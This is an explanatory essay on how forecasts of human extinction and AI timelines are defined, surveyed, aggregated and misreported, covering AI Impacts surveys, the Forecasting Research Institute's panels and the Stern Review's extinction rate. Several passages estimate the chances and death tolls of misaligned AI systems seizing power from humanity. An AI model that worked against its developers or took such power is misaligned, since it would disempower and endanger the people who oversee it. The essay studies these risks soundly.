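# How forecasts of human extinction and AI timelines are checked, and how their sources are weighed

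## What a catastrophe forecast claims, and four questions to ask of it

A catastrophe forecast is a claim about how likely a disaster is to kill a large part of humanity, cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects, usually by a given date. These disasters include nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and, most prominently in recent years, artificial intelligence that escapes human control. Scientists, philosophers, AI developers and enthusiasts all publish such forecasts, and governments have begun to ask for them. The US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in 2022, and in response Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) assessed these risks for RAND, a policy research organisation.

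AI timelines are closely related forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work. Most readers see either kind of forecast as a single number, such as a 10% chance of extinction or AGI by 2050. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, complain that public debate about AI is full of bold claims and rarely produces forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong.

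Many of the numbers come from superforecasters, who are selected for accuracy, and domain experts, who are selected for knowledge of the subject. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reserves the word "superforecaster" for people who did well in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments on questions about events up to about two years away. In 2022 the Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Two analysts classified applicants by their publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements. Both labels describe how people were selected, which doesn't establish that they are good at forecasting the year 2100.

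### The parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has five parts: an event, a deadline, a probability, the conditions it assumes, and a rule for settling afterwards whether the event happened. Public statements usually lack several of them. Futurism's *AI Caramba* reported that Paul Christiano, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told a podcast there was maybe a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. This gives a probability range, but the event combines a takeover with mass death, and "many" could mean several hundred million people, while "most" means over four billion. The remark as reported has no deadline or stated conditions, and nobody could settle it without first deciding what counts as a takeover. Such gaps are normal in conversation, but a later writer who quotes "a 20% chance of doom" has filled them in, perhaps without noticing.

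*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked an expert panel, a standing group that answers new questions every month, how likely it was that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Because a vote settles the question, panelists are forecasting when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when it arrives. A panelist who expects AGI in 2045 but doesn't expect most of the panel to agree until 2055 should answer with the later date.

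Forecasts of "AGI" can be settled by very different rules. One question in the 2022 tournament depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and the superforecasters' median was about 21% by 2050. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median for this was 13% by 2070. A later deadline cannot make the same event less likely. Part of the gap may come from who answered (around 30 superforecasters for the Bostrom question, 78 for the survey) and from the survey's lack of rewards for accuracy. But the experts' median also fell, from 45.5% by 2050 to 25% by 2070, and the change of definition seems the most likely cause.

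### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Extinction needs a definition, as Greaves (2023) shows in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, at the latest when the universe runs down, so the worry must be about premature extinction. And if our descendants evolved into a different species that lived as well as we do, *Homo sapiens* would be gone without any disaster. Greaves therefore settles on the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The organisers of a 2022 forecasting tournament needed something easier to count, so they treated a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

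Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. In *Existential Risk*, Bostrom adds to extinction the "permanent and drastic destruction" of intelligent life's potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord's shorter definition, quoted beside Bostrom's in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves gives cases in which people survive. A nuclear war might leave a small remnant at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging, or an oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the whole world. The word "permanent" makes such forecasts hard to check. Someone who watched the regime take over could be nearly sure that an existential catastrophe had happened and still be wrong, because the regime might fall eighty years later.

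The U.S. Code defines "existential risk" more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, so a lasting dictatorship is not included. A civil servant and a philosopher who both estimate existential risk can therefore be estimating the likelihood of different events.

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity without necessarily ending it. Ezra Karger, who worked on the 2022 tournament, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the organisers set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. An event can be both a global and an existential catastrophe, or only one of them. A pandemic that killed 15% of people and then ended would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. If machines permanently seized power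 without killing anyone, that would be an existential catastrophe but not a global one.

So one person can give very different numbers for different outcomes. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems (systems that work against their developers' intentions) seized effectively all power. He guesses a 25% chance of literal extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. Across both cases, the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but they distinguish outcomes that the word "doom" groups together. On his account, a takeover leaves humanity disempowered and its future much worse even if everybody lives.

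Someone might accept Greenblatt's figures, put the chance of an AI takeover this century at 20%, regard any takeover as an existential catastrophe, and think that six takeovers in ten would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a few years. (The 20% and the six in ten are invented.) That person's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI takeover would be 20%, of a global catastrophe 12%, and of extinction 5%, so three news reports could each correctly quote a different number.

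Forecasts from real groups show the same spread. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median domain expert in the tournament gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. Comparing the experts' 20% with the superforecasters' 1% mixes a difference between events with a difference between groups. The groups still disagree about each event, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion left both groups' forecasts roughly unchanged.

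A follow-up study in 2023 examined why the two camps disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned domain experts, and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Nobody could verify a collapse that long, and the definition doesn't cover a prosperous dictatorship. The final medians were 0.12% for the sceptics and 20% for the concerned group. The researchers also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. The concerned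 group's estimate was therefore more than 100 times the sceptics' on the first question, but only a third higher on the second. "AI sceptic" is a poor description of someone who sees a 30% chance of disaster over a thousand years. Since the event and the deadline both changed, the comparison can't show how much each narrowed the gap.

### What a median leaves out

A timeline is normally reported to the public as one year, the median. The forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened by that year. The two invented forecasters below have the same median.

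| Chance of AGI by | Forecaster with a narrow spread | Forecaster with a wide spread |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | under 1% | 20% |
| 2040 | 5% | 35% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 95% | 60% |
| 2100 | over 99% | 75% |

Two forecasters can both "predict AGI in 2050" when one gives a narrow range of dates and the other a wide one. The wide forecast gives a much higher chance of AGI by 2030, which matters to a government deciding whether to have safeguards ready by then. It also gives a higher chance that AGI won't arrive this century. If AGI came in 2032, the forecaster with the narrow range would have been badly wrong, while the other would be only mildly surprised.

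Actual spreads look more like the wide one. Another 2022 tournament question asked when a single AI system would pass a set of tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. The domain experts' median was 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100, though it comes from only nine people. Each median is much closer to the early end of its range than to the late end, because the event could be delayed by many decades but could not happen before 2022. The two ranges overlap for 65 years, which the medians alone don't show.

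AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points of the spread instead of the median. Surveyed AI experts gave a 20% chance of full automation of human work by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Quoting both points takes barely more space than quoting a single year and is much harder to misread, provided the reader remembers that the forecast leaves a 40% chance outside that range.

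### Forecasts with an "if" in them

The panel's AGI question shows how easily a condition goes missing. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked for the year, *supposing that this happens*. The median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. (Superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.)

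It is tempting to shorten this to "experts put even odds on AGI by 2050". They did not. The even odds apply only inside the 80%, and to recover the plain forecast one has to multiply:

P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, given before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, and leaves 20% for no agreement before 2100. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the panel's points for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057, some seven years later than the conditional forecast's date of 2050. These figures are approximate, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and combining them may not give any one panelist's opinion.

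Other conditions are left unstated. A risk estimate may assume that governments will react to the danger, or that they won't, and changing that assumption can change the estimate. During the 2023 study, six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of the six attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Those three had changed their minds about the response, and may still have thought the technology just as dangerous as before.

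### Yearly risk and century risk

Some forecasters give risk per year and others per century, and the conversion is not a matter of multiplying by 100. If the risk in each year is r, the chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − r)^100. The chance of at least one catastrophe in the century is whatever remains:

century risk = 1 − (1 − r)^100

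A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to 9.5% over a century. A yearly risk of 1% comes to 63%, not the 100% you would get by multiplying by 100. The formula can also convert a risk over a longer period into a yearly one. Spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, the experts' 6% for extinction is about 1 in 1,300 a year, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 1 in 7,800. Some people find the yearly figures easier to compare with other dangers.

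The assumption that risk is spread evenly is a strong one, though. Suppose the risk is 1% a year for ten years and then vanishes, because humanity has either solved the problem or succumbed to it. The century total is 9.6%, almost the same as for a steady 0.1% a year. Over a thousand years, the steady risk climbs to 63% while the other stays at 9.6%. Forecasters in the 2023 study differed in this way. The concerned group put most of its probability in the years before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the millennium. A reader cannot tell from a century figure which of these patterns the forecaster has in mind.

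### The four questions

Anyone who comes across a forecast of this kind can put four questions to it, and they order everything that follows.

1. Did the forecaster say it?
2. What does it mean?
3. Have events borne any of it out?
4. How good are the reasoning and the forecaster?

The most common confusion about forecasts is between reporting one and verifying it. For example, a volcanologist, Dr Marsh, might tell a conference that there is a 5% chance of an eruption before 2050 that kills a tenth of humanity. A newspaper prints the figure. A fact-checker finds the recording, telephones Marsh, and rates the story "true". Twenty more outlets then repeat it, each with a link to the fact-check. Everyone involved has worked honestly, and there is now overwhelming evidence that Marsh said 5%, but none of it is new evidence about volcanoes. That would have to come from the geological record, or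 from checking whether the smaller eruptions that Marsh predicted for earlier years took place. Similarly, if the newspaper had misheard 5% as 50%, its report would be false, but the mistake would not make Marsh's forecast any worse.

Forecasts of human extinction can never be checked against events in time for the result to be useful. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback on accuracy and few good proxies for the long-run outcome. The tournament's experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.4%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the question of who will have been right if people are still here in 2100. Both groups thought survival overwhelmingly likely, so it would do little to show which forecast was better. A reader choosing between 3% and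 0.4% today has to rely on the arguments and the track records of the people making them.

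## What a survey percentage on extinction or AI progress measures

A survey percentage summarises one group's answers to one question, and a different group can give a very different number. In 2023 the research organisation AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, asked nearly the same question, gave a median answer in the 40% to 60% band. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most. But the Harvard survey also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, offered bands instead of a blank box, and took place more than two years later, so the difference in audience may not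 explain the whole gap.

### How AI Impacts makes its figures

AI Impacts has published results from three surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team recruited for the 2023 survey by starting with everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading venues (five conferences and a journal). They had about 21,800 names and, after some emails bounced, 18,459 working addresses. Some 3,270 people opened the survey and 2,778 answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. For the 2022 survey, the team had written to a random half of the people who had published at only two of the conferences, roughly 4,300 people, and 738 (17%) replied.

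In a headline about these surveys, "AI researchers" means people who had recently published at certain venues and were willing to answer. Someone who builds AI systems at a company but never publishes could not have taken part.

Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, which keeps the survey to about 16 minutes. Each of the 39 questions about particular tasks went to only about 250 people. The 2023 survey had three wordings of the extinction question, and each respondent saw one of them. Everyone also received a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that such machines will exist one day and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

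The organisers then summarise thousands of answers in one figure. On the extinction question quoted above, the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. Both summaries are correct, but the median is much closer to what a typical respondent thinks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years" from the 2023 survey, but that question also covered permanent disempowerment, and its median answer was 5%.

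Dates need more processing. Each respondent gives three points, for example a 10% chance within five years, 50% within twenty and 90% within fifty. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points, entering "never" as 100 million years, and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%. If one respondent gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50% by 2047, although neither thinks the chance is 50%.

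A fourth survey took place in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. They still seem to be unpublished as of December 2026.

### Do half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of extinction?

In 2022, AI Impacts asked 162 people how likely it was that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, so at least half of them answered 10% or higher. This result fits the often repeated claim that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, but the 162 people were 22% of those who replied to the survey and under 4% of those invited.

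The 2023 survey gives a better test. The figures below come from the journal paper and an earlier version by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
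| AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

"Half" is accurate for one of the four wordings. Across the three extinction wordings combined, close to half (47%, or about 1,230 of 2,637 people) gave a probability of 10% or more. The 2022 result was not a fluke of a small sample, because the same wording produced the same median when four times as many people answered it.

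The word "extinction" is a bigger problem for the claim, because none of the four questions asks about extinction alone. Three of them add disempowerment, and the fourth gives extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind, and Grace thinks extinction's share may be low.

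It would be more accurate to say that, depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of the researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something comparably bad. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting the race to build superintelligence, but it cites the survey carefully. It quotes the 38%, attributes it to "survey respondents", and keeps the condition that AI outperforms humans at all tasks.

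The accurate wording for these figures is "at least 10%", not "more than 10%", though the journal paper uses both for the same percentages. If 51% of people had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%, but it was exactly 10%. Many people probably answered exactly 10% because they like round numbers, so the share who answered more than 10% could be much smaller.

The table also shows that people asked about extinction through loss of control of AI gave higher answers, by about three percentage points on average, than people asked about extinction from AI by any route. The first risk is part of the second, so it can't be larger. The software had assigned the wordings at random, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance between random groups of this size. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Whatever the explanation, the answers can't all be careful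 estimates of the same risk.

Other surveys of the field don't agree closely either. In a 2019 survey mentioned by Grace and colleagues, 524 researchers from two of the same conferences gave "extremely bad" outcomes a median probability of 2%. AI Impacts found a median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### Who did not answer

Researchers have criticised the surveys, including some who were invited to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume the arrival of machines that not every researcher expects. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted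 it because the questions gave no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the organisers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that busy senior researchers would ignore the emailed invitation.

Some critics point to the organisers' connections. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources. Many of the movement's members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other critics point to the response rate, or to how few people answered a given question.

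Grace replied to these objections in the FAQ on 31 October 2025. She explains that the numbers of respondents are small because questions were assigned at random. Few respondents skipped the extinction questions, since 95% answered one of the three wordings and 97% answered the broader question. A random quarter of a sample gives a less precise estimate than the whole sample, but it isn't biased. The margin of error on a share near 50% is about eight points either way with 162 people and about four with 661.

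In 2023, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few unworried people could have quit in disgust before reaching the extinction questions. In Grace's worst case, the least worried 5% all left early and the least worried 5% of the remainder skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

This defence is weaker for the 2022 survey, which only 73% finished. If the 27% who didn't finish had all been the least worried, the true median would be the answer at about the 32nd percentile of those who did, which could be far below 10%. The 2023 survey had few dropouts and reproduced the 2022 figure, which is better evidence for it.

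The 5% median is probably not the result of worried researchers being keener to take part. Grace's strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given "very little" or "a little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought about these effects "a great deal". The invitation also described the topic as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and offered $50 to everyone who took part.

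The team also looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry, women, highly cited authors and people in Asia were all less likely to respond. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, against 5% for those educated in Europe or North America, so correcting for the lower response rate in Asia would raise the figures. Senior people may reply less often, as Mitchell says, but this seems to matter little. Of respondents with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was 48% among those with 20 years or more in their field.

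So the reply answers the complaints about small numbers and skipped questions, at least for 2023, and makes it very unlikely that enthusiasts dominated the sample. It doesn't show what the 85% who didn't respond think. In the pooled results, 47% of respondents gave a 10% chance or more. If every non-respondent would have answered below 10%, the share among everyone invited would be 7%. If they would all have answered 10% or more, it would be 92%. Neither extreme is believable, but suppose non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to give 10% or more. The share would then be about 27%, or roughly a quarter of AI researchers instead of half.

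People who refuse such surveys because they think the surveys do harm, as Dietterich did, are missing from every subgroup of respondents. The 5% median among people who had thought little about the subject therefore cannot rule out that their absence skews the results. Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested to her that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents. If they did, and all of them would have answered below 10% while the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 47% would fall only to 43%, though that estimate depends on a very rough poll.

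The funding is harder to assess. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and saw no systematic effect on response rates. This is some evidence that the affiliations didn't change who replied, but it doesn't address Dietterich's complaint about the organisers' choice of questions.

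Even a perfect sample wouldn't make the answers accurate. Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and Grace agrees that their predictions are inconsistent and unreliable. People used to assert that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and she defends the surveys on the narrower ground that they show this is false. A rough figure of 5% is enough for that purpose, but an insurer would need a much more precise one to set a premium.

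The journal paper reports that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the subject gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That figure is best not used, because it contradicts another table in the paper, which puts the same group's median for that outcome at 5%. On the extinction questions, people who had thought more gave a higher median, 9% compared with 5%, but as the paper notes, worry may have led them to think about the subject in the first place.

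### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

Forecasts of AI progress are even more sensitive to wording. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 people when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the pooled answer was a 50% chance by 2047. They asked 774 people when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and the pooled answer was a 50% chance by 2116.

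The 69-year gap is strange, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. Once machines can do all of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply than a human, they can do the surgeon's job. The date for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier. Both questions were also explicitly about what was feasible, not what employers would adopt.

The organisers don't know why the answers differ so much, but they suggest some possible reasons. Only the version about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the version about occupations, respondents answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate may well lead them to give a later date for all jobs.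 The same gap of more than sixty years appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it didn't come from one unusual sample.

A smaller change in how the question was asked also moved the date. Half of the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone within a fixed number of years, such as 20, and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a fixed probability. For machines that can do every task, the first group put the 50% point 34 years away and the second put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these answers, which correspond to about 2057 and about 2040.

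Survey percentages also depend on the method of analysis. The 80% chance of full automation by 2103, quoted earlier, comes from Tom Adamczewski's 2024 study for AI Impacts of the same series of surveys. It can't belong to the same forecast as a 50% chance by 2116, because the chance that something has happened by a given date can't be lower for a later date.

Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because the wording stayed the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The conferences added in 2023 don't explain this, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers. Researchers probably changed their minds because of the rapid progress of those months, which included the launch of ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence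 Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the shift was a response to evidence or a continuation of the habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of very small risks. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others saw examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers would shift as far. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. She also points out that people who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher answers. These points are reasonable,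 but nobody seems to have tested them by giving AI researchers the "1 in X" format.

### The 23% that was not a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its monthly panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to avoid some of these weaknesses. The panel has more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, and the institute asks them for their reasons. Because the same people return, researchers can follow how individuals change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that this may help separate real changes of view from noise. Events will settle most of the questions, so the institute can eventually grade the panelists' forecasts.

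The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outdoes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which is a forecast share of votes. But when the institute published its first results in November 2025, it reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard noticed the error in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and compares it to an election, where forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean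 giving them a 55% chance of winning.

The pseudonymous forum writer titotal took up the criticism in December 2025 and worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and we ask for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The expert thinks that the panel would fail to recognise rapid progress 10% of the time, and would wrongly report it 20% of the time. The panel can choose "rapid" correctly or by mistake, so the two chances add up:

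P(panel chooses rapid) = 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

An expert who believes the probability is 23% would then answer 36%. If the panel errs 10% of the time in both directions, the answer is (0.23 × 0.9) + (0.77 × 0.1), or about 28%. titotal slightly overstates the case in adding that the answer can equal the belief only if the expert trusts the panel completely, because the two kinds of error can cancel out. If the panel misses rapid progress 10% of the time and wrongly reports it 3% of the time, the answer is again 23%. Readers of the published figure can't tell whether the errors cancelled out.

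LEAP's actual question, about the share of votes, adds another complication. In titotal's example the panel has 57 members. The expert expects 49 of them to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 to choose it otherwise, and still puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. The best single answer depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best answer is the weighted average:

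0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3

That is about 21 people, or 37% of the panel. If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best answer is the median outcome, which is 13 people, or 23%, because there is a 77% chance that the number will be 13. (The post gives 20 and 11 people because of arithmetic errors.) This 23% matches the expert's 23% belief only by coincidence, since 13 would remain the best answer if the belief were 5% or 45%.

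According to titotal, LEAP scores forecasts by squared error. We can therefore work backwards from an answer of 23% to what the panelist might believe about AI progress. The vote shares in this table are invented, except for the third row, which uses titotal's example.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing "rapid" if it isn't | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
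|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 86% | 23% | under 1% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

All of this assumes that panelists understood the question and did the arithmetic. The question and its three scenarios ran to three and a half pages, and at least one superforecaster on the panel has admitted misreading it. Some of the answers behind the 23% may be probabilities of rapid progress and others may be forecasts of a vote, and there is no way to separate them now.

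The institute accepted the criticism. By 2 December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will judge the state of AI to be closest to the rapid scenario.

It also defended asking the question this way because people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a direct question about rapid progress could never be scored, but votes can be counted. Ezra Karger of the institute adds that a panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully predict what the others will say. He also argues that the mistake doesn't greatly affect the results, because each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal agrees that a problem with one question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the rest.

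The defence is a good reason to include the question, but not to read the answer as a belief about AI. Someone who predicts that half the panel will choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the vote will be unanimous either way, or may think that the panelists will vote roughly at random. titotal suggests asking panelists directly how likely rapid progress is, and then asking how the panel will vote. Only the second answer can be scored. The panel's AGI question, described earlier, avoids part of this problem because it asks for the probability of a majority vote, not the size of the vote.

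The correction doesn't address another of Bouchard's complaints. Even the slow scenario has AI doing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and no option describes near-stagnation. Bouchard suspects that this anchors panelists to expect fast progress. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" allows for progress slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. To learn whether the choice of scenarios shifts the answers, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a different set of scenarios, as AI Impacts did with its tasks and occupations.

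## How forecasts change when they are reported and repeated

A forecast's meaning can change as it is repeated, even if the number stays the same. The 23% in the AI panel's first results was misreported in a single step, and the people who had produced it could correct the error. Other figures are passed along by many more people. Critics traced in detail one that began as an assumption in a 2006 report on the economics of climate change. Ten years later, it was the basis for telling magazine readers that they were more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

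### How an assumption became an estimate

The economist Nicholas Stern led the 2006 review for the British government. Cutting emissions costs money now and mostly benefits people who will live later, so Stern's team had to decide how much a distant benefit should count. Many economists give later benefits less weight simply because they come later. Stern rejected that on ethical grounds, but accepted a small reduction because a meteorite or a nuclear war might leave nobody to enjoy the benefit. His team therefore had to include a yearly chance of human extinction in its model, and set it at 0.1%.

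Leaving aside a separate adjustment for future people being richer, the weight on a benefit that arrives after t years is the chance that humanity is still there to receive it:

weight = (1 − 0.001)^t = 0.999^t

At 0.1% a year, a benefit 100 years away keeps 90.5% of its weight (0.999^100). If the team had chosen 1% a year, the benefit would have kept only 37%, and strong action on climate change would have looked much less worthwhile. Economists argued about the rate because it affected how much future benefits counted.

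The 9.5% of the weight that disappears is also the model's chance of extinction within the century. Stern's team remarked that this seemed high, because at such a rate it would be surprising that humanity had lasted so long. At 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000. Humanity's survival doesn't refute the figure as a forecast, because nuclear weapons are new, but the team's remark shows how little it was claiming for the figure. In Dietz, Hope and colleagues (2007), *Reflections on the Stern Review (1)*, Stern and three co-authors called this kind of modelling supplementary to the review's account of physical risks and warned against making it central.

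Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) revived the number in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report they wrote for the Global Challenges Foundation while at two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. The fullest account of what happened next is *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), an email from the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman to a journalist. According to Sandman, the body of the report described the Stern Review as "suggesting" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. A full-page pull quote repeated this and added that "if this estimate is correct", the typical person would be over five times as likely to be killed by an extinction event as on the road. Sandman considers "suggested" technically accurate but misleading, and "estimate" plainly false. Elsewhere in the report, the team made clear that nobody can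 robustly estimate the yearly risk of extinction.

On 29 April 2016 Robinson Meyer wrote about the report for The Atlantic in *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*. He originally wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the 0.1% and that the Global Challenges Foundation "estimates" a 9.5% chance of extinction within a hundred years. The subheading repeated the comparison with car crashes but left out the "if" that made it conditional.

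The arithmetic was correct. Meyer gave an American's chance of dying in a car crash as 1 in 9,395 a year, or 1 in 120 over a lifetime, which implies a lifetime of about 78 years. Over 78 years, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction comes to 7.5%, roughly nine times the 0.8% for cars, so "more than five times" was cautious. The error was in what the 0.1% was taken to mean, and checking the calculation would not have revealed it.

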